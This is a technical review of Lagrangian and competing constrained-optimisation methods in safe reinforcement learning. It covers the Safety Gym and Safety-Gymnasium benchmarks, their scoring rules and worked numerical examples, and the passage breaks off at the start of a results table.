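# Lagrangian Baselines in Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: Results on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

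## The safety problem, the test suites and how results are scored

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error while keeping the harm it does below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program in training) observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over millions of such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent has to try different actions to learn, and some of them are dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the older of the two test suites described below, gives the example of a factory robot arm. Early in training, the arm may swing about at random and hit a person standing nearby.

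Researchers usually measure harm as a second number alongside reward, called the cost, and cap it. The simplest deep learning methods for this take a standard algorithm and subtract a weighted cost from its objective. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when cost is over the cap and falls when it is under. Most newer methods are expected to beat these Lagrangian baselines. The comparison depends on results from a small number of shared simulated tasks, chiefly those of Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, and on how those results are converted into scores.

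### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a threshold for each. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, Cᵢ(π) for its expected total of cost i, and dᵢ for the threshold on that cost. The problem is then:

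maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

A policy that meets every inequality is feasible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper behind Safety Gym, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the common formalism for the field. For their own experiments they cut it down to one constraint on the plain total over an episode, where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t:

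maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, and the expectation E means that the limit applies to the average cost per episode. With d at 25, a policy with a cost of zero in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth is feasible. Stricter versions of the constraint cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, cap the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or set a separate limit for every state. The large comparisons on these suites use the plain average.

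### Why a limit and not a fine

An alternative to constraints is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe act from the reward. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the best policy may be to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In the constrained version, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

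Ray and colleagues make two objections to the fixed penalty. The first is that nobody can tell what level of safety a given penalty will produce without running the algorithm. A small penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and a severe one can stop it from learning anything. This seems right, and it is the practical reason nearly everyone in the field works with limits. The second is that a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training, even when the final policy is safe. That is true, but a CMDP does not solve this problem by itself either. It defines which policies are acceptable but does not specify how to stay among them while learning, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Standard methods that keep no memory of past experience must continue to have unsafe experiences to learn from them.

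Another argument for a cost limit over a fixed penalty is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A limit marks that point. A fixed penalty still applies to every unit of cost below it, so it can push the agent to give up reward for more safety than is required.

Critics of the constrained approach reply that it only moves the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.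 The benchmarks don't test this dispute, since every environment comes with its cost function already written.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated rooms in which one of three robots must complete a task while avoiding things it should not touch. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

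The robots face three tasks, each with an empty practice level and two levels with constraints.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What incurs cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Moving towards and reaching a series of goal areas | Hazards (marked circles on the floor) | More hazards, and vases (fragile blocks) |
| Button | Approaching and pressing whichever button is lit | Hazards, gremlins (moving objects) and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
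| Push | Getting to a box and moving it into a goal area | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars (fixed obstacles) |

Three robots, three tasks and two levels make 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent has to rely on its sensors rather than a memorised route. These sensors include a simulated lidar that registers the direction and distance of nearby objects. The cost is 1 for any step on which the robot does something unsafe, however many things it has touched, and 0 for any other step.

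Episodes last 1,000 steps. For their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which allows an average of one unsafe step in forty. The environments supply a cost signal but no limit, so users choose their own. The main Safety-Gymnasium results also use 25.

Running the whole suite takes a lot of computation. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps per run and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds (independent runs from different random numbers) in each environment. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend a subset of six environments that covers every robot, task and level. Four of the six use the Point robot, and only one uses a walking robot.

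### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym connected to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a library called mujoco-py, which was no longer supported after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite at Peking University to use MuJoCo directly. They kept the three robots and the three tasks, but adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car, which tended to oscillate. Raw scores on the same task are therefore not strictly comparable between the two suites.

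They added two robots for the navigation tasks: Racecar, which steers and accelerates more like a real car, and Ant, a second four-legged walker. They also promoted Circle to a full task. Safety Gym had included it only for debugging. With the robot at position (x, y), moving at velocity v, and a circle of radius ρ around the origin, the reward at each step is:

v · (−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|)

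The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly anticlockwise, and the denominator is smallest when the robot is on the circle. Cost is 1 whenever |x| exceeds a set bound, which lies inside the circle. A robot that follows the full circle therefore goes out of bounds twice per lap, so the best safe path has to leave the circle to stay within bounds.

The velocity tasks are the larger change. Six simulated bodies that are standard in reinforcement learning research (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d) earn reward for running forward, and each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. Safe reinforcement learning papers had used such tasks for years, but there was no official version. Unlike the navigation tasks, they have no clutter or random layouts, and speed both earns the reward and incurs the cost. When Ji and colleagues trained PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization,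 a standard algorithm) without a constraint, four of the six bodies exceeded the speed limit for roughly 900 or more of the 1,000 steps. On the first level of Goal with the Point robot, PPO's cost was 48. An agent that must keep its cost under 25 can do so in the velocity tasks by running more slowly, but in navigation it must learn to see obstacles and go round them.

Five robots, four tasks and two levels make 40 constrained navigation environments, and the velocity tasks bring the single-agent total to 46. Ji and colleagues also tested eight multi-agent velocity tasks. The suite includes camera-based tasks and a pair of robotic hands too, but these matter little to the argument over Lagrangian baselines.

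One criticism of Safety Gym in the Safety-Gymnasium paper is that costs of 0 and 1 discard information. A robot incurs the same cost for nudging a vase as for sending it flying, and the same cost for hitting two obstacles at once as for hitting one. The criticism is fair, although the costs in Safety-Gymnasium's own Circle and velocity tasks are also 0 or 1.

### The code libraries, and who still maintains them

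OpenAI released its algorithms alongside Safety Gym under the name Safety Starter Agents. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OmniSafe*, note that this code has had no updates since its release and depends on a version of the TensorFlow library that has been obsolete for years. Most later comparisons rely on one of three replacements:

- SafePO is the library that came out with Safety-Gymnasium, with 16 algorithms, most of them in a file of their own, and it produced that paper's results.
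- OmniSafe, from the same Peking University group, is a larger modular framework that also covers methods which learn from stored data or from a learned model of the environment.
- FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) is a smaller package, built on the Tianshou library, whose developers put their effort into speed and carefully tuned settings.

Neither suite is getting much maintenance in 2026. OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no further updates, a status still shown this year on SourcePulse's *safety-gym* page. Safety-Gymnasium's repository was updated as recently as 4 December 2025, but the software is ageing. It depends on fixed versions of MuJoCo and other components and does not support Python 3.11, according to the project's own description as copied in the software index Ecosyste.ms (*safety-gymnasium* record).

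The libraries look dormant. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, rated OmniSafe stale in June 2026, when its last change dated from 17 March 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization* record, checked in May 2025, dates SafePO's last change to 20 March 2024. The group's own page, PKU-Alignment, still lists both libraries and Safety-Gymnasium as public, and none of them is archived. FSRL's developers name two maintainers and invite bug reports, but it is unclear whether anyone is working on it in 2026. If the code doesn't change, benchmark runs from this year and 2024 can use identical software, but any errors in it stay unfixed.

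### The scores

Raw rewards are hard to compare across tasks. An unconstrained Humanoid collects about 9,000 points in an episode, while a Point robot pushing a box collects about one. Both suites therefore divide an agent's reward by the reward of PPO trained on the same task without regard to cost. Below, R and C are the agent's average episode reward and cost, R₀ and C₀ are the same quantities for unconstrained PPO, and d is the cost limit.

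normalised return = R / R₀

A normalised return of 0.5 means that the agent earned half of what PPO earned. Values can exceed 1, even though PPO has no constraint to respect, because PPO is only one algorithm and sometimes learns a task badly. On the first level of Push with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues report a normalised return of 5.30 for one constrained method, because PPO earned so little there.

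The suites part ways over cost. Safety Gym counts only the cost above the limit and compares it with PPO's excess:

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C₀ − d)

The ε is a tiny number (one millionth) that prevents division by zero in case PPO itself stays within the limit. A score of 0 is full compliance, and a score of 1 means that the agent broke the limit by as much as PPO did. Safety-Gymnasium has a simpler measure, in which anything above 1 is a violation:

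normalised cost = C / d

Suppose the limit is 25, PPO's cost is 100 and an agent's cost is 40. Safety Gym's normalised violation is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2, which means the agent exceeds the limit by a fifth as much as PPO does. Safety-Gymnasium's normalised cost is 40 / 25 = 1.6, which means the agent is 60% over the limit. If the agent's cost fell to 10, the violation would be 0 and the normalised cost 0.4, so only the Safety-Gymnasium figure shows how far an agent is below the limit.

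The two measures can also disagree about which of two breaches is worse. Ji and colleagues report that CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which solves an approximate constrained problem at every update, had a cost of 27.44 on the first level of Goal with Point and 43.73 on the first level of Button with Car. The Button result is much worse by normalised cost (1.75 against 1.10), but the Goal result is worse by normalised violation (about 0.11 against 0.05), because that measure divides the agent's excess cost by PPO's, and PPO's cost on the Button task was close to 400.

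All of these describe an agent once it has been through training. Safety Gym has one more measure, for what happened on the way:

cost rate = total cost over all of training / total number of environment steps

An agent whose cost averages 25 per 1,000-step episode over the whole of training has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate over a count of violations above the limit because every unsafe step is a possible accident, even in an episode that stays within the limit. They call the choice "potentially controversial" and acknowledge that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average away a bad start. When they combine results from many environments, they divide the cost rate, too, by PPO's.

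Under Safety Gym's rule, every feasible agent ranks above every infeasible one, whatever their rewards. On the Goal task just mentioned, CPO earned a reward of 20.52 at a cost of 27.44. CUP, a projection method that improves reward first and then moves the policy back towards the limit, earned only 11.99, but it ranks higher because its cost of 18.15 is within the limit and CPO's is not.

If two feasible agents have had the same amount of training, one dominates the other when it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates, so they are unranked. Ray and colleagues compare whole algorithms in the same way, using averages over environments and seeds, but they relax the feasibility test so that the average normalised violation should be zero or "within noise of zero". They do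 not define how much noise is acceptable.

Ji and colleagues use a simpler rule in Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, they mark as best the method with the highest reward among those within the limit, and their results tables have no column for cost rate. A method that incurred large costs for most of training but finished under 25 is therefore not marked down.

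## How the competing algorithms enforce a cost limit

Every method in these comparisons uses the same training loop. The agent follows its current policy for several thousand steps, then the algorithm averages the cost of the finished episodes and updates the policy. The methods differ in how the update uses the cost.

### PPO and TRPO

Most of the methods build on one of two standard algorithms, both of which use advantages. An action's reward advantage, A_r, estimates how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually earns from the same state. If A_r is positive, the update should make the action more likely. Both algorithms keep each policy change small because experience gathered under the old policy is unreliable for judging a very different one.

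TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) does so with a hard limit. It caps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, at a small number δ. Write Δθ for the change in the network's parameters, g for the gradient of reward, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. TRPO treats reward as linear and the divergence as quadratic, which gives a problem with a known solution:

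maximise gᵀΔθ subject to ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Δθ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

H has a row and a column for every parameter in the network, so TRPO approximates H⁻¹g with an iterative method instead of inverting H.

PPO gets a similar effect from first derivatives alone. Let w be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO's objective is:

maximise E[min(w·A_r, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_r)]

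With ε at the usual 0.2, the objective stops improving once a good action has become 20% more likely, so the gradient stops increasing that action's probability.

To compare the constrained methods, suppose a robot's policy has just two parameters, speed and steering. Near the current policy, each unit of speed adds 4 to the episode reward and 10 to the cost, while each unit of steering adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ be ½, so an update can be any step of length up to 1. TRPO ignores cost and increases speed by 0.8 and steering by 0.6, which is predicted to raise the reward by 5 and the cost by 8.

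### PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag

The Lagrangian versions replace the constrained problem with a contest between the policy and the multiplier, which Ray and colleagues write in max-min form:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

If the policy's cost is over the limit, the inner minimisation can make the total as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the lowest it can go is R(π), with λ at zero. The best policy for the whole expression is therefore the best feasible policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier proof that the constrained problem has no duality gap, which means that solving this penalised version can in principle solve the original. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, though, so the algorithms take turns adjusting λ and the policy. One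 update goes like this:

1. Average the cost C of the episodes just finished.
2. Adjust the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is its learning rate.
3. Combine the two advantages: A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ), where A_c is the cost advantage, the amount of extra cost that followed an action.
4. Run an ordinary PPO or TRPO update with A in place of A_r.

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the combination into a weighted average. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that without this division, a large λ produces very large parameter changes and destabilises learning. The division matters more for PPO-Lag than for TRPO-Lag, because TRPO's trust region fixes the length of the step however large the objective is. Stooke and colleagues also train one network to predict reward and another to predict cost. Some earlier Lagrangian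 methods used a single network to predict the penalised reward, but those predictions go out of date whenever λ changes quickly.

Versions of PPO-Lag differ in small ways even within one library. OmniSafe's source code combines the reward and cost advantages before passing the result to PPO's clipped objective. The code sample on OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page clips only the reward part, so nothing in that objective stops a single update from making a costly action far less likely. The page also puts the multiplier update after the policy update, while the source code puts it before.

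How fast λ moves depends on the optimiser, and here the printed rule can mislead. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the library's documentation, has a short example in which λ starts at 0.001, its learning rate is 0.035, the measured cost is 50 and the limit is 25. It doesn't give the resulting λ. A plain gradient step would be:

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

But according to the same documentation, SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about the size of the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so the first update raises λ from 0.001 to only about 0.036.

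When λ is 0.876, the combined advantage weights reward at 53% and cost at 47%. When λ is 0.036, the weight on cost is about 3%. In the two-parameter example, TRPO-Lag moves in the direction (4 − 10λ, 3), so the next update would lower the predicted cost by 8.5 with λ = 0.876 and raise it by 7.7 with λ = 0.036.

If the cost stays at 50, Adam needs 25 updates to bring λ to 0.876. Spoor and colleagues use 20,000 environment steps per update, so 25 updates would take 500,000 steps, a twentieth of SafePO's standard run of 10 million. Adam also discards much of the information about how large a violation is. A first cost reading of 26 moves λ as far as a first reading of 200, and later in the run a violation's size matters only relative to other recent violations.

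OmniSafe lets users choose the optimiser for λ, so the plain update rule in its documentation matches the actual update only when they choose plain gradient descent. A paper that reports a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 without naming the optimiser leaves out an important detail about how λ was updated.

### Overshoot and oscillation

The usual problem with these methods is that the penalty increases too late and then stays high for too long. In the two-parameter example, the cost holds steady when λ is 0.4, rises when λ is lower and falls when λ is higher. If the cost is above the limit of 25 and rising, λ increases, and the cost begins to fall once λ passes 0.4. But λ keeps increasing until the cost is back down to 25, and by then the penalty is much too strong. The cost drops well below the limit, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily until λ has come down. By that time, λ is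 already falling towards a value that is too low again.

Stooke and colleagues put this in terms of control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically runs a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it is controlling. In continuous time, with policy parameters x, violation g(x) and multiplier learning rate α, training follows an equation of the same form as that of a weight on a spring:

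ẍ + Aẋ + α·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0

The middle term damps the oscillation, and its strength A depends on how sharply reward and cost curve as the parameters change. The policy settles at the limit if the damping is strong enough, but swings back and forth across it if the damping is weak. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

Adam can make the overshoot worse because it also averages the direction of recent gradients. Suppose the cost in the SafePO example stays at 50 for 25 updates, then drops to 20 and remains there. With Adam's default settings, λ keeps rising for another 16 updates, from 0.876 to about 1.08, before it starts to fall. The plain rule would lower λ immediately.

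Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate reduced the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent learned less of the task. Faster updates also conflict with the theory, because proofs that Lagrangian methods converge to a feasible policy generally assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Those proofs allow for many unsafe policies before convergence, so I would not take them as much assurance of safety during training.

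### PID-Lagrangian

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is to let λ respond to more than the running total of violations. Their rule computes it from three quantities at each update, where C_prev is the cost at the previous update:

Δ = C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, C − C_prev)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The integral term is the update rule of the plain Lagrangian method, which is recovered by setting K_P and K_D to zero. It is needed because it is the only term that keeps growing while a small violation persists. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does, which adds friction to the spring equation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not oppose decreases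 in cost.

Suppose K_P and K_D are 0.01, K_I is 0.001, the running total I has reached 125, and the cost has just risen from 40 to 50. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.1, so λ is 0.475. If the cost then falls to the limit of 25, the proportional and derivative terms become zero and λ drops to 0.125 in a single update, whereas the plain rule would leave λ at its peak.

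The PID method has more settings and is more sensitive to noise. The average cost over a few episodes fluctuates, and the proportional and derivative terms pass those fluctuations straight into λ, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. OmniSafe's version has two smoothing constants, a delay for the derivative term and a cap on the penalty, in addition to the three K values. Published "PID" results may not use all three terms. Spoor and colleagues set K_D to zero and the other two to 0.0001, and describe this as the most common configuration in practice. With those values, a cost 25 above the limit contributes 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term and adds 0.0025 per update through the integral term.

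OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation gives a different formula, which multiplies the three terms by a learning rate and adds them to the old λ. Under that formula, the proportional term would also accumulate and lose much of its damping effect. This is probably a documentation error, since the settings listed for the class include no learning rate.

Every method with a learned multiplier is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If a task's rewards were ten times larger, the λ needed to balance them would be ten times larger too, 4 instead of 0.4 in the two-parameter example. A learning rate that suits one task can therefore be far too low for another. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that the two always have equal influence when λ = 1. Spoor and colleagues use the same correction in all their runs.

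### CPO

CPO does away with the slowly learned multiplier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the cost limit to TRPO's problem and solve the whole thing afresh at every update. With b for the gradient of cost and c = C − d for the current violation, the problem is:

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to c + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Both reward and cost are linear here, and the limit on policy change is quadratic, so with a single constraint there is an exact formula for the answer. It has the form:

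Δθ = (1/μ) · H⁻¹(g − λb)

μ sets the length of the step, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier on cost. CPO calculates both from the current data at each update and then discards them. In the two-parameter example, a cost of 25 is already at the limit, so CPO changes only the steering parameter and gains 3 reward. Here λ is 0.4, the balancing value that TRPO-Lag would need many updates to find. At a cost of 28, CPO reduces the speed parameter by 0.3 to remove the excess cost of 3, and λ is 0.49. At a cost of 17 or below, the ordinary TRPO step is already safe, so λ is zero.

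Trouble starts when the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. This happens when c is greater than √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), which in the example means any cost above 35. CPO then drops the reward altogether and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

When the cost is 40, this recovery step lowers the cost by 10 and the reward by 4. In both cases, a line search then shortens the step until the estimates from the collected data satisfy the constraints.

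CPO comes with a guarantee, but a weak one at ordinary settings. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy is feasible, an exact solution of the update (before the linear and quadratic approximations) has a cost of at most:

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the term added to d is about 1,400 times ε_C. When each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is almost meaningless if ε_C is 0.07, which adds about 98 to d.

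The practical algorithm also introduces errors from three sources, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) identify in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*: the finite sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate handling of H⁻¹. Suppose the true cost in the example is 28 but the sample average is 24. CPO then allows the cost to rise by one more unit, even though it is already over the limit.

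Errors that are always in the same direction do more damage. If the linear approximation regularly underestimates the policy's cost by 5, CPO can remain 5 over the limit because it keeps no running total of past violations. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the excess was gone. This may partly explain why CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all the Safety Gym tasks, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors.

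Achiam and colleagues expected some of this, so they left a margin in most of their experiments by constraining the sum of the cost and a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues left this estimate out of their version, so the CPO in the Safety Gym results differs slightly from the CPO in the original paper.

### PCPO and CUP

Projection methods separate the two jobs that CPO does together. PCPO, from Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first takes a full TRPO step for reward. It then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linear cost constraint:

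Δθ = s − max(0, (bᵀs + c) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b

Here s is the TRPO step, and L determines how distance is measured. If L is the identity matrix, it is the ordinary distance between parameter values. If L is H, it approximates the KL divergence between policies. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, projecting with the ordinary distance kept the policy closer to the constraint but made reward fluctuate, while the policy improved more steadily with the KL projection. A poor estimate of H can make the KL projection move the policy in a bad direction.

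The projection always has a solution, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step, and Yang and colleagues argue that it therefore recovers from violations better than CPO. In the two-parameter example, the two methods predict these changes:

| Current cost | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | PCPO: reward | PCPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +3.0 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 28 | +1.7 | −3 | +0.6 | −3 |
| 40 | −4.0 | −10 | −4.2 | −15 |

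PCPO gains less reward in the first two rows because it undoes the TRPO step's increase in speed and doesn't use the freed-up length for more steering. In the last row it removes the whole violation in one step, but that step has length 1.6, well outside the trust region of 1. The linear prediction is least reliable there, and PCPO has no line search to catch errors. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues' worst-case bounds on reward and cost for a policy that already violates the constraint both get looser as the violation grows.

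CUP (Constrained Update Projection) keeps the two stages but carries out both with gradients alone. The first stage improves reward with a PPO-style update. The second trains the network to stay close to that improved policy while reducing cost, by minimising:

KL divergence from the improved policy + λ · (estimated change in cost)

The weight λ is updated as in PPO-Lag: it changes by η(C − d) but never goes below zero. CUP's projection is therefore approximate, and its strength depends on past violations. If λ is too low when the cost rises sharply, the second stage will not bring the policy back to the limit, and CUP can respond late and overshoot the limit, as PPO-Lag does.

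### FOCOPS

FOCOPS (the method of Zhang and colleagues) also has two stages, but the first happens on paper. Instead of asking which network parameters are best, it asks which probabilities would be best if the policy could assign any probability to any action, subject to the cost limit and the trust region. That problem has a closed-form answer:

π*(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp((A_r − λA_c) / τ) / Z(s)

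Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ is a temperature that controls how far the new policy departs from the old one. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions in a state. The fast action has reward and cost advantages of +1, and the slow action has −1 for both. If τ is 1 and λ is 0, the best policy picks the fast action 88% of the time. With λ at 1, the reward and cost advantages cancel and the probability stays at 50%. With λ at 2, it falls to 12%.

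A network generally cannot reproduce these ideal probabilities in every state, so the second stage trains it to match them as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The training gradient excludes any state in which the policy has already moved further than δ. This method avoids the matrix H, which removes two of CPO's three sources of error but leaves the sampling error.

The formula needs values for λ and τ, and computing the right ones at each update would be too expensive. Zhang and colleagues fix τ by trying several values. For λ they start from the exact derivative, find that one of its terms depends on the unknown ideal policy, and set that term to zero on the grounds that the ideal policy is close to the current one. What is left is:

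λ ← λ + α(C − d), kept between 0 and a maximum

This is the Lagrangian rule with a cap, and α is its learning rate. The FOCOPS paper writes ν for this multiplier and uses λ for the temperature. The quantity A_r − λA_c also appears in the training gradient, as in PPO-Lag. To stay close to the old policy, FOCOPS uses a KL term and drops some states, whereas PPO-Lag uses clipping. A multiplier that adjusts late or is badly scaled will still hurt FOCOPS. The closed-form result also assumes that the current policy is feasible, and when it isn't, the algorithm relies on λ to bring the cost down.

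### P3O

P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a fixed penalty, but applies it only to cost above the limit. It minimises a single loss:

−E[min(w·A_r, clip(w)·A_r)] + κ · max(0, E[max(w·A_c, clip(w)·A_c)] + (1 − γ)(C − d))

The first part is PPO's objective with the sign reversed. The second estimates how far the new policy's cost will exceed the limit. Its clipped cost term uses a max to keep the estimate cautious, as the min does for reward. The factor 1 − γ puts the violation on the same scale as the advantages. When the predicted cost is within the limit, the outer max is zero and the update optimizes only reward.

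This avoids a problem with ordinary fixed penalties, which penalize cost even when it is within the limit. The penalty weight κ also doesn't have to be exact, because under the method's theory, any κ at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution as the constrained problem. In the two-parameter example, ignoring clipping and scaling, the correct multiplier at a cost of 25 is 0.4. The best step still raises cost by about 3 when κ is 0.3, but it is pure steering, the same as CPO's, when κ is 1 or 20.

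κ matters again once the policy is well over the limit. From a cost of 40, a κ of 1 lowers cost by 8.9 and reward by 2.2, while a κ of 20 gives almost the same step as CPO's recovery, with reward all but ignored. A high κ also makes the gradient change abruptly whenever the predicted cost crosses the limit. And since the prediction comes from sampled data, P3O can misjudge which side of the limit it is on. Its designers offer a scheme for adapting κ, but rely on clipping and normalised advantages to make one fixed value work across tasks.

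### What each method leaves to tune

None of these methods is free of settings, including the ones whose designers present them as a way to avoid tuning a multiplier.

| Method | Multiplier or penalty | Settings that govern the constraint | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag | λ, learned over many updates | Initial λ, learning rate, optimiser, optional cap | Late penalty, overshoot, oscillation |
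| PID-Lagrangian | λ, computed from current, past and rising cost | K_P, K_I, K_D, smoothing, derivative delay, cap | Noise passes into λ |
| CPO | λ, solved from scratch at each update | δ, accuracy of the H⁻¹ approximation, line search | Approximation errors leave cost above the limit |
| PCPO | None kept; the projection sets the correction | δ, choice of distance | Long steps when far over the limit |
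| CUP | λ, learned over many updates | Initial λ, learning rate, clip range | Projection too weak while λ catches up |
| FOCOPS | λ, learned over many updates | Initial λ, learning rate, cap, τ, δ | Late penalty, badly chosen τ |
| P3O | κ, usually fixed | κ, clip range | κ too low, abrupt switching at the limit |

The formulas don't separate Lagrangian baselines from their competitors as sharply as the label suggests. FOCOPS and CUP learn a multiplier by the same rule as PPO-Lag, and CPO computes one at every update. Even P3O needs a penalty at least as large as the multiplier that a Lagrangian method searches for. Other methods deliberately combine features of both groups. Dai, Ji and colleagues propose APPO (Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization), which keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the squared deviation from the constraint. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that such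 a quadratic penalty damps oscillation in much the same way as their proportional term, so APPO is closely related to PID-Lagrangian.

If FOCOPS beats PPO-Lag in a benchmark table, the use of a multiplier can't be the reason, since both have one. The cause could be their different ways of staying near the old policy, or one could have had a better initial λ or learning rate.

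## The case for Lagrangian baselines over CPO

Joshua Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to avoid a slowly learned multiplier, and in their first experiments it seemed to keep agents safer than a Lagrangian method did. Two years later, the Safety Gym study found that Lagrangian methods kept agents safer than CPO on a larger set of tasks. Achiam was also joint first author of that study, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

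### CPO's first comparison

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues used two tasks, Gather and an early version of Circle. In Gather, the robot earned 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point robot and an ant on both tasks and a simple humanoid only on Circle, for a total of five environments. They ran five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

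"Constrained Policy Optimization," the paper that introduced CPO, used as its baseline primal-dual optimization (PDO), the algorithm now called TRPO-Lag. PDO used the same trust-region steps and line search as CPO but learned its multiplier gradually. The paper tested multiplier learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. PDO usually ended within the limit too, but exceeded it at times during training. In the ant's Circle task, PDO roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, until the ant learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point robot safe, but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that a high starting value doesn't generally solve the problem, because the multiplier eventually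 comes down and the agent may then learn a new skill that needs a higher one.

This case against Lagrangian methods was reasonable but limited. It concerned safety during training more than safety of the final policy, and it relied on five environments and a baseline with two learning rates.

### The reversal on Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms in 2019: unconstrained PPO and TRPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO. They trained each with three seeds on all 18 constrained environments, for a total of 270 runs and 10.8 billion steps. The cost limit was 25 throughout, and they tuned the settings for each class of algorithm by hand.

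The table gives normalised return followed by normalised violation at the end of training. Unconstrained PPO, the yardstick for both, scores 1 on each.

| Algorithm | All 18 environments | Point | Car | Doggo |
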